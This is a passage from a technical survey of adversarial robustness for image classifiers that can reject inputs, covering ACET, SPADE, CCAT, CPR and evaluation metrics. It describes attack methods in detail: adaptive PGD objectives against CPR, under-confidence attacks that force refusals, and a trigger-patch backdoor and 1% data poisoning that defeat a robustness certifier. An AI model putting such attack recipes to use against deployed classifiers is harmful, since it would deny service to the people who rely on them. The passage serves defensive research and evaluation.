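3. In that region, the score of class k is α⟨v_k, x⟩ + a_k, where v_k and a_k are fixed. Unless two classes tie for the fastest growth, the leading class pulls ahead of every other in proportion to α.

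The confidence in the leading class k is then

$$\frac{1}{1+\sum_{l\neq k} e^{\alpha\langle v_l-v_k,\,x\rangle+a_l-a_k}}$$

and approaches 1. With two classes, equal constants and a lead that grows by 0.1 per unit of α, the confidence is 0.73 at α = 10, 0.993 at α = 50 and 0.99995 at α = 100.

The theorem holds for almost every direction, as long as no two classes have identical v in any region. Any confidence threshold below 1 will therefore accept some inputs that resemble nothing in the training data. Temperature scaling doesn't help, because dividing the scores by 2 only means α has to be about twice as large. A network could avoid the problem if all classes had identical v in every region that extends to infinity, but Hein and colleagues consider it an open question how training could enforce this.

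The theorem does not apply directly to images because their pixel values are bounded, but the effect still appears in practice. Hein and colleagues scaled up random noise until an ordinary CIFAR-10 network was 99.9% confident, which took a median factor of 8.1. After they clipped the scaled inputs to valid pixel values, the network was still more than 95% confident on 99.9% of them.

Radial basis function networks behave differently. Each training point contributes to the scores by an amount that shrinks rapidly with distance, so far from all training points, every score is close to 0 and the softmax probabilities are nearly equal. Hein and colleagues give a formula for what distance is enough, but leave finding deep networks with the same property as an open problem.

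### Training on noise

Their own remedy, adversarial confidence enhancing training (ACET), leaves the architecture unchanged and trains the network to have low confidence on noise. Half of each batch consists of ordinary images with their labels, and the other half of blurred noise or photographs with shuffled pixels. For each noise image, ACET searches within an L-infinity distance of 0.3 for the point where the network is most confident, then lowers the confidence there. The table shows mean confidence for CIFAR-10 networks, including one trained on noise without this search.

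| Test inputs | Ordinary training | Noise, no search | ACET |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 test images | 0.949 | 0.946 | 0.948 |
| Noise | 0.825 | 0.100 | 0.100 |
| Noise optimized for confidence | 1.000 | 0.985 | 0.112 |
| House numbers (SVHN) | 0.800 | 0.327 | 0.263 |
| Photographs from other classes (CIFAR-100) | 0.764 | 0.761 | 0.764 |
| Adversarial examples, budget 0.1 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.633 |

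Training without the search produced low confidence on noise, but not on slightly altered noise. Adding the search extended low confidence to house numbers, but not to unfamiliar photographs that resemble the training images. ACET also lowered confidence on adversarial examples, although it had never trained on them. But a threshold that accepts 95% of test images still accepted 59.0% of these adversarial examples, and 97.5% on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes.

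The theorem still applies to ACET networks. On CIFAR-10, noise had to be scaled by a median factor of 45.3 to reach 99.9% confidence. After clipping, 3.4% of the images still had a confidence above 95%, compared with 50.2% on SVHN.

CCAT's published distal results on SVHN and CIFAR-10 come from a much milder test than these experiments. Stutz and colleagues let the attacker move only 0.03 from the random starting image, a tenth of the distance Hein and colleagues allowed. CCAT may hold up at the larger distance too.

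### Rejecting by distance instead of confidence

If confidence can rise again far from the training data, a model could instead measure how far an input is from that data. *Provably Safeguarding a Classifier from OOD and Adversarial Samples* (Atienza, Labreuche and colleagues, 2025) introduces SPADE, which measures this distance in feature space, the network's internal representation of the input. SPADE finds the distance from an input to its k-th nearest training example of the predicted class, and abstains if that distance is extreme.

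SPADE sets its cutoff for extreme distances using extreme value theory, which describes the largest values in a sample. For each class, it fits a standard extreme-value curve to the unusually large neighbor distances in the training set. The user chooses a probability τ, and the curve gives the radius R beyond which the model abstains. Classes whose examples are more spread out get a larger radius.

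The guarantee concerns an attacker who perturbs a training image of class c until the network predicts class c′. It assumes that the feature map is K-Lipschitz, meaning that changing the input by some amount changes the features by at most K times as much. Let D be a distance that separates the features of the two classes with probability 1 − τ. If the model accepts the perturbed image, its features lie within R of a training example of class c′. The original features were at least D away from that example, so the attack must have moved them by at least D − R. With probability at least 1 − τ, the model therefore either abstains or has received a perturbation of size

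$$\varepsilon \ge \frac{D-R}{K}$$

If D = 10 and R = 2, a network with K = 4 resists every perturbation smaller than 2. With K = 400, the limit is 0.02. The guarantee weakens as the bound on K grows, and SPADE doesn't retrain the network to make K small. Atienza and colleagues report that the limit is positive in their experiments, but it could still be too small to matter.

Another weakness of the proof is that the paper's formula defines D for two images drawn at random from their classes, but the attacker influences which training example ends up nearest. The text describes D as based on the smallest distances between the classes, which would be safer, but the formula does not define it that way.

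The experiments are also a weak test of the guarantee. Atienza and colleagues attacked with a single gradient step of size 0.001 to 0.004. The smallest is a quarter of one brightness level and would be lost to rounding when the image is saved with whole-number values. On CIFAR-10, a threshold that caught 95% of the attacked images would also have rejected about 54% of genuine ones. Using the distance to the nearest neighbors without the extreme-value curve gave almost the same result. On CIFAR-100, plain confidence did slightly better at this threshold.

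None of these attacks targeted the distance measure. An attacker who knows the network can change an image so that its features move closer to those of training examples from the wrong class. When *Learning to Verify* attacked a simple Mahalanobis detector in this way on CIFAR-10, every adversarial example evaded detection.

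## What should rejecting an input cost?

Robust error with detection counts a rejection as an error only when the input is clean, so a model can score well even if it rejects inputs that have barely changed. *Stratified Adversarial Robustness with Rejection* gives an example on MNIST. CCAT rejects only 1.82% of clean digits, and its robust accuracy with detection is 75.50% at an L-infinity budget of 0.4. Yet for 99.30% of the digits, it rejects some version in which no pixel has changed by more than 0.02, or about 5 brightness steps out of 255.

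CCAT's training targets explain this result. A perturbation of 0.02 is only a fifteenth of the training budget on MNIST, but it already lowers the target for the true class to 0.55. The original experiments used a confidence threshold of about 0.85 on MNIST, and the target falls below that at a perturbation of about 0.005, little more than one brightness step. A CCAT network that met its targets perfectly would therefore reject almost every digit that an attacker had altered.

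### Attacks that force a refusal

An attacker can exploit rejection by lowering the model's confidence until it rejects an input it would have labeled correctly. *On the Robustness of Adversarial Training Against Uncertainty Attacks* (2024) calls this an under-confidence attack. It also describes a variant that lowers confidence where the model is right and raises it where the model is wrong. The predicted labels stay the same, so someone who checks only the labels would not notice the attack.

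Suppose a service receives 100,000 digits a day, and a person spends five seconds on each one the model rejects. At CCAT's rejection rate for clean digits, the work takes about two and a half hours a day. If attackers perturbed every digit and CCAT rejected 99.3% of them, the work would take 138 hours a day.

Lorenz, Kwiatkowska and Fritz (2021), in *Availability Attacks Against Neural Network Certifiers Based on Backdoors*, describe the damage with two formulas. Let a be the share of inputs the model rejects. If u stands for average usefulness, such as accuracy, and c for the average cost of handling an input, then

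$$u_{\text{total}}=(1-a)\,u_{\text{model}}+a\,u_{\text{fallback}},\qquad c_{\text{total}}=c_{\text{model}}+a\,c_{\text{fallback}}$$

Suppose a model is right 95% of the time and the inputs it rejects go to a simpler backup that is right 70% of the time. Raising the rejection rate from 2% to 99% lowers overall accuracy from 94.5% to about 70%. A human backup may keep accuracy high, but people need seconds where a model needs milliseconds, so costs rise.

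Lorenz and colleagues attack systems that accept a label only if a certifier can prove that no allowed perturbation would change it. Their attacker interferes with training so that a white 4-by-4 patch in the corner of an image, the trigger, makes the proof fail. When the attacker controlled training on MNIST, the share of triggered digits that the certifier could verify at a perturbation budget of 0.04 fell from 95.7% to 10.5%. The share stayed at 95.6% for digits without the trigger, so ordinary testing would not reveal the attack.

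An attacker who can only add training data can insert randomly labeled images containing the trigger, which keeps the network from learning a stable answer for them. Lorenz and colleagues report that poisoning 1% of the training data can lower certified robustness by up to 95 percentage points. This version of the attack is less predictable, and in one case it caused certified mistakes instead of refusals. The certifier still verified 93.6% of triggered digits, but the network labeled only 8.8% of them correctly.

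A model's owner can also cause refusals deliberately. *Confidential Guardian* (2025) shows how to train a network to be uncertain about chosen kinds of input while still labeling them correctly. *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025) points out that an institution could use this to deny service without altering any input or poisoning any data.

### When a refusal costs little

Laidlaw and Feizi justify not penalizing rejection by arguing that, in many safety-critical applications, abstaining on an adversarial example does less harm than a wrong answer. *When Not to Classify* (2017) makes a similar case for medical screening, robots and financial transactions, where a rejection can trigger a cautious action instead of an aggressive one. Rejecting an input may also reveal less to an attacker trying to copy the model by querying it.

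The argument is strongest when the attacker is the one who suffers from the refusal. If someone alters their own photograph to fool a face-recognition lock, the door should stay locked. The argument is weaker when the refusal harms other people. Lorenz and colleagues give the examples of a sticker on a traffic sign that could make every passing self-driving car hand control back to its driver, and code hidden in a popular software library that could send thousands of harmless apps to an app store's human reviewers.

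The fallback must also be reliable, because a refusal that passes an input to the wrong expert can be almost as harmful as a wrong label. Montreuil and colleagues tested a system that sends each CIFAR-100 image either to a model or to one of three simulated experts, one of them weak. Small perturbations that misdirected the images lowered accuracy from 72.8% to 17.2%, or to 13.4% when the attack sent them to the weak expert. Their defense, SARD, raised accuracy under the same two attacks to 49.8% and 64.8%, but lowered it to 67.0% on clean images.

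### Pricing a rejection by the size of the perturbation

The simplest way to penalize rejection is to add a fixed loss. ATRO adds the same loss for every rejection, and Shah and colleagues use a fixed penalty between 0 and 0.5 for both clean and perturbed inputs. *Stratified Adversarial Robustness with Rejection* instead reduces the penalty as the perturbation grows. A model should be able to label an image that has barely changed, but rejection may be the best response to a large change.

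The paper uses two kinds of rejection loss, where r is the size of the perturbation and ε the budget:

$$\ell_{\text{step}}(r)=\mathbb{1}[r\le\alpha_0\epsilon],\qquad \ell_{\text{ramp}}(r)=\left(1-\frac{r}{\epsilon}\right)^{t}$$

Under the step loss, rejecting a perturbation of up to a share α₀ of the budget is as bad as a wrong label, and rejecting a larger one is free. The ramp loss falls gradually from 1 to 0, and does so faster for larger t. The attacker chooses whichever perturbation does the most damage, so the total robust loss is

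$$L_\epsilon(f)=\mathbb{E}\left[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon}\max\Big(\mathbb{1}[f(x+\delta)\notin\{y,\bot\}],\;\mathbb{1}[f(x+\delta)=\bot]\;\ell(\|\delta\|)\Big)\right]$$

The table gives the loss for three images.

| What an attacker can achieve | Step, α₀ = 0.1 | Ramp, t = 2 | Ramp, t = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| a rejection, from 5% of the budget | 1 | 0.90 | 0.81 |
| a rejection, from 50% of the budget | 0 | 0.25 | 0.06 |
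| an accepted wrong label, at the full budget | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Average | 0.67 | 0.72 | 0.63 |

Developers often do not know how harmful a rejection will be once the model is in use, so the paper recommends reporting the whole robustness curve, 1 − R(α) for every α between 0 and 1. The robust error R(α) is the share of images for which an attacker can cause either a rejection with a perturbation of at most αε or an accepted wrong label with a perturbation of at most ε.

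At α = 0, a rejection counts as a mistake only if the rejected image is the clean one, so R(0) is the robust error with detection. At α = 1, every rejection within the budget counts as a mistake, so R(1) is the ordinary robust error. For the three images in the table, R(α) is 33% at α = 0, rises to 67% at α = 0.05 and reaches 100% at α = 0.5.

The total robust loss follows directly from the curve. For the step loss it is R(α₀), and for the ramp loss it is a weighted average that emphasizes small perturbations:

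$$L_\epsilon=t\int_0^1 R(\alpha)\,(1-\alpha)^{t-1}\,d\alpha$$

These losses measure avoidable rejections better than they measure an operator's expenses. A reviewer spends the same five seconds on a rejected image whether the attacker changed it a little or a lot, so a fixed cost may be more realistic when people review rejected images. The paper notes that the cost could also depend on the input, since failing to read a stop sign is worse than failing to read a parking sign.

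### How much of the benefit remains

Charging for small rejections need not remove the advantage of being able to reject. Take any classifier without a reject option, and build a second model that rejects every input within δε of the classifier's decision boundary, where δ is between 0 and 1. The paper's Theorem 1 states that the second model's error R(α) is at most the original classifier's robust error at the budget

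$$\epsilon'=\max\{(\alpha+\delta)\,\epsilon,\;(1-\delta)\,\epsilon\}$$

The two terms correspond to the two ways an attacker can succeed:

1. If the model rejects a perturbation of size αε, the perturbed input is within δε of the boundary. The clean input is therefore within (α + δ)ε of it.
2. If the model accepts a wrong label at distance ε, every input within δε of that point has the same wrong label. One of them lies on the line back to the clean input, only (1 − δ)ε away from it.

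In Tramèr's construction of a detector from a classifier, α = 0 and δ = 1/2, so ε′ is half the budget. For other values of α, the best choice is δ = (1 − α)/2, which gives ε′ = (1 + α)ε/2. If rejection counts as an error only for perturbations up to a tenth of the budget (α = 0.1), the classifier has to withstand 0.55ε instead of 0.5ε. If every rejection counts (α = 1), it has to withstand the full ε, and the reject option brings no benefit. CCAT's rejection of tiny perturbations is therefore a weakness of that method that other rejecting models can avoid.

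The paper's example assumes a classifier that makes no mistakes on clean inputs, all of which are at least 3ε/4 from the boundary, and sets δ = 1/4. If the attacker's budget ε is 8 steps, a clean input can be as close as 6 steps to the boundary. The model rejects everything within 2 steps of the boundary, which is 4 to 8 steps from that input in the direction of the boundary. The prediction therefore stays correct if the attacker moves the input less than 4 steps, and the model rejects the input if the attacker moves it further, up to the full 8.

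The step loss is therefore zero for any α₀ up to 1/2 (ignoring the exact boundary case). Without rejection, the attacker could have moved the input just over 6 steps and caused a wrong label, for a loss of 1. But an input 9 steps from the boundary, which the original classifier would have labeled correctly under every allowed attack, is now rejected if the attacker moves it 7 or more steps. If rejecting large perturbations carries a high loss, the reject option increases the loss on this input.

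### Rejecting when the label is unstable

The paper's defense, consistent prediction-based rejection (CPR), approximates this construction. It is the label-stability check that did best in the retests at larger budgets. A deep network's distance to its decision boundary is too hard to compute exactly, so CPR searches for a nearby change of label with PGD:

1. Label the input with an ordinary classifier, usually one with adversarial training.
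2. Starting from the input itself, run PGD within a small "consistency radius" to make that label less probable.
3. Reject the input if the label at the end differs from the first one. Otherwise, return the first label.

CPR needs no training of its own and has no confidence threshold. On CIFAR-10 it searches for 10 steps within a radius of 0.0055, or 1.4 brightness levels, and rejects about 5% of correctly labeled clean images. On MNIST it searches for 20 steps within a radius of 0.1 and rejects about 1%.

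To measure the whole robustness curve, an evaluator needs two kinds of attack. An inner attack looks for a small perturbation that the model rejects, and an outer attack looks for any allowed perturbation that it accepts with a wrong label. Write T(x) for the image at which CPR's search ends. The strongest outer attack tries each wrong class j in turn and maximizes that class's probability at both points:

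$$\log h_j(x)+\log h_j(T(x))$$

Here $h_j$ is the classifier's probability for class j. One inner attack does the reverse, making a class probable at x but improbable at T(x). Another lowers the classifier's confidence at x, because CPR's search can easily change a low-confidence label. A third lowers confidence at both x and T(x).

T(x) is itself the result of an attack, so PGD cannot easily compute how it changes with x. The paper uses a standard workaround, backward pass differentiable approximation. PGD still computes T(x) exactly, but its gradient calculation assumes that T(x) changes by the same amount as x. This is reasonable when the consistency radius is small, though it ignores how a change in the image would affect the search for T(x).

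### Results for CPR

The table gives the total robust loss on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 8/255. "Threshold" means a confidence threshold, and lower values are better.

| Training | Rejection | Step, α₀ = 0 | Step, α₀ = 0.05 | Ramp, t = 2 | Ramp, t = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial | threshold | 0.500 | 0.501 | 0.507 | 0.503 |
| TRADES | threshold | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.503 | 0.501 |
| Adversarial | rectified confidence | 0.512 | 0.513 | 0.518 | 0.515 |
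| Adversarial | extra "abstain" class | 0.533 | 0.533 | 0.533 | 0.533 |
| CCAT | threshold | 0.723 | 1.000 | 0.984 | 0.969 |
| Adversarial | CPR | 0.433 | 0.433 | 0.443 | 0.435 |
| TRADES | CPR | 0.429 | 0.429 | 0.438 | 0.430 |

Counting rejections of slightly changed inputs as errors raises CCAT's loss from 0.723 to 1.000 and hardly affects any other method. The loss of the network with an extra class does not change, because the attack almost never makes it abstain. At α₀ = 0.05, the attacker may change each color value by only 0.4 of a brightness step. Rounding would erase this, so a practical attack would need at least one full step, which is still invisible.

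CPR lowers the loss by about seven points compared with a threshold on the same kind of network. The figures come from 1,000 images and one training run, but the gain is larger than sampling error alone would explain. The size of the gain is also plausible. The consistency radius is 17.5% of the budget, so if the search were exact, the theorem would limit the error at α = 0 to the base classifier's robust error at 6.6/255. That classifier mislabels 15.2% of clean images and 52.4% of images attacked at 8/255. Interpolating between these gives a limit of about 46%, close to the measured error of 43.3%.

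The comparison changes when large rejections also count. The next table gives robust error in percent. The last column is a lower bound because it uses only the most successful inner attack rather than all of them combined.

| Dataset | Training | No rejection | CPR, α = 0 | CPR, α = 0.2 | CPR, α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Adversarial | 15.3 | 3.9 | 4.3 | 87.7 |
| MNIST | TRADES | 10.7 | 4.2 | 4.3 | 99.6 |
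| SVHN | Adversarial | 54.9 | 44.2 | 44.2 | 57.4 |
| SVHN | TRADES | 48.0 | 38.0 | 38.0 | 49.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | Adversarial | 52.4 | 43.3 | 43.3 | 55.6 |
| CIFAR-10 | TRADES | 51.3 | 42.9 | 42.9 | 54.1 |

On MNIST, an attacker with the full budget can make CPR reject most digits when the network is adversarially trained and nearly all of them when it is trained with TRADES, although the same networks without rejection label 84.7% and 89.3% of digits correctly under attack. The networks are reliable up to a perturbation of about 0.3, and the check extends 0.1 beyond the input, so rejections begin at around 0.2, or two thirds of the budget. This also explains CPR's worst results under the ramp loss. At t = 1, its loss on MNIST is about 0.29, compared with 0.095 for TRADES with a plain threshold, which also has a lower loss at t = 2 and t = 3. CPR with these settings is therefore a poor choice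 for an operator who wants answers to heavily distorted digits.

### Costs and doubts

Each CPR decision on CIFAR-10 takes 12 forward and 10 backward passes through the network. If a backward pass takes twice as long as a forward pass, this is about 32 times the work of an ordinary classifier. The delay may be acceptable for screening uploaded images, but it matters for a camera that has to process dozens of frames per second.

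Defenses that run an optimization on each input have a poor record. *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses* (2022) re-evaluated nine of them, not including CPR. Several weakened a classifier that was already robust, and the others brought minor improvements but took a lot of computation. CPR is less likely to weaken its classifier because it uses its search only to decide whether to reject an input, never to change the label. But the search makes CPR slow to attack, because the attack takes at least 27,000 steps per image and each step has to repeat the 10-step search.

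The evidence is mixed on whether the paper's attacks found most of CPR's weaknesses. On CIFAR-10 with adversarial training, robust accuracy with detection was 57.5% under an outer attack that ignored CPR's search and 57.4% under one that included it. Either the simple attack was already close to the best possible, or the approximate gradient through the search was of little use. Results varied much more across the inner attacks on MNIST. With adversarial training, between 12.3% and 65.8% of digits were still accepted and labeled correctly, depending on the attack.

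No independent attack on CPR appears to have been published. The closest evidence comes from the similar check by Palumbo and colleagues. Its robust accuracy differed by almost 18 points between two of their own tests. CPR's advantage over a plain threshold is only about seven points, so a moderately better attack could remove it.

### What common measures leave out

The measures used in this field differ mainly in how they treat a rejection.

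| Measure | Rejecting a clean input | Rejecting a perturbed input |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on accepted inputs at a fixed TPR | limited by the threshold | removes the input from the count |
| Robust error with detection | an error | free |
| Total robust loss | an error | costs less as the perturbation grows |
| Loss with a fixed charge | the fixed charge | the fixed charge |
| Ordinary robust error | an error | an error |

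Pang and colleagues measure accuracy on accepted inputs, and their 95% TPR limits only how many clean inputs a model can reject. Suppose one model accepts 90 of 100 attacked images and labels 54 of those correctly, while another accepts 10 and labels 9 correctly. The second model has the higher accuracy, 90% against 60%, although it gives a sixth as many correct answers.

Many papers on detection instead report the AUC, the area under the curve that plots detected attacks against false alarms. It equals the probability that the detector scores a randomly chosen clean image as more normal than a randomly chosen attacked one. Suppose the detector scores 90% of attacked images as less normal than every clean image, and the other 10% as more normal than every clean image. The AUC is 0.90, but no threshold that accepts any clean images can stop those 10%, and an attacker would concentrate on producing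 more of them. A detector can also raise its AUC by rejecting perturbed images that the classifier would have labeled correctly.

Recent work has begun to limit rejections under attack directly. In *Robustness Meets Uncertainty*, Sournac, Ben Jmaa and Braeckeveldt (2026) require the model to accept a minimum share of attacked inputs and aim for the lowest error rate among those it accepts. They compared many versions of adversarial training and found that several raised robust accuracy but made uncertainty a worse guide to which answers were wrong, which can make the remaining mistakes harder to reject.

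Their own method, evidential adversarial training (EV-AT), has the network output an amount of evidence for each class. Adding 1 to each amount and dividing by the new total gives the class probabilities. With three classes and evidence of 8, 0 and 0, the probabilities are 9/11, 1/11 and 1/11. With no evidence, each is 1/3. The model rejects inputs whose probabilities are too evenly spread. Training uses PGD to search for the perturbation that changes the evidence most, and trains the network to keep the evidence the same under that perturbation.

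CCAT trains a network to lose confidence when someone perturbs an image, whereas EV-AT trains it to keep both its label and its confidence, which should also make refusals harder to force. Sournac and colleagues prove that if $\log(\text{evidence} + 1)$ changes by at most ρ for every class, each class's probability changes by a factor of at most $e^{2\rho}$. For ρ = 0.1 the factor is 1.22, so a confidence of 0.9 cannot fall below 0.73. Training encourages small changes but does not guarantee any particular ρ.

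They report that EV-AT offers a better combination of accuracy and uncertainty than earlier methods on CIFAR-10, averaged over clean images and AutoAttack. But AutoAttack is designed only to change the predicted label. An attacker who wanted inputs rejected would lower the model's confidence instead, and could push the share of accepted inputs well below its level under AutoAttack.
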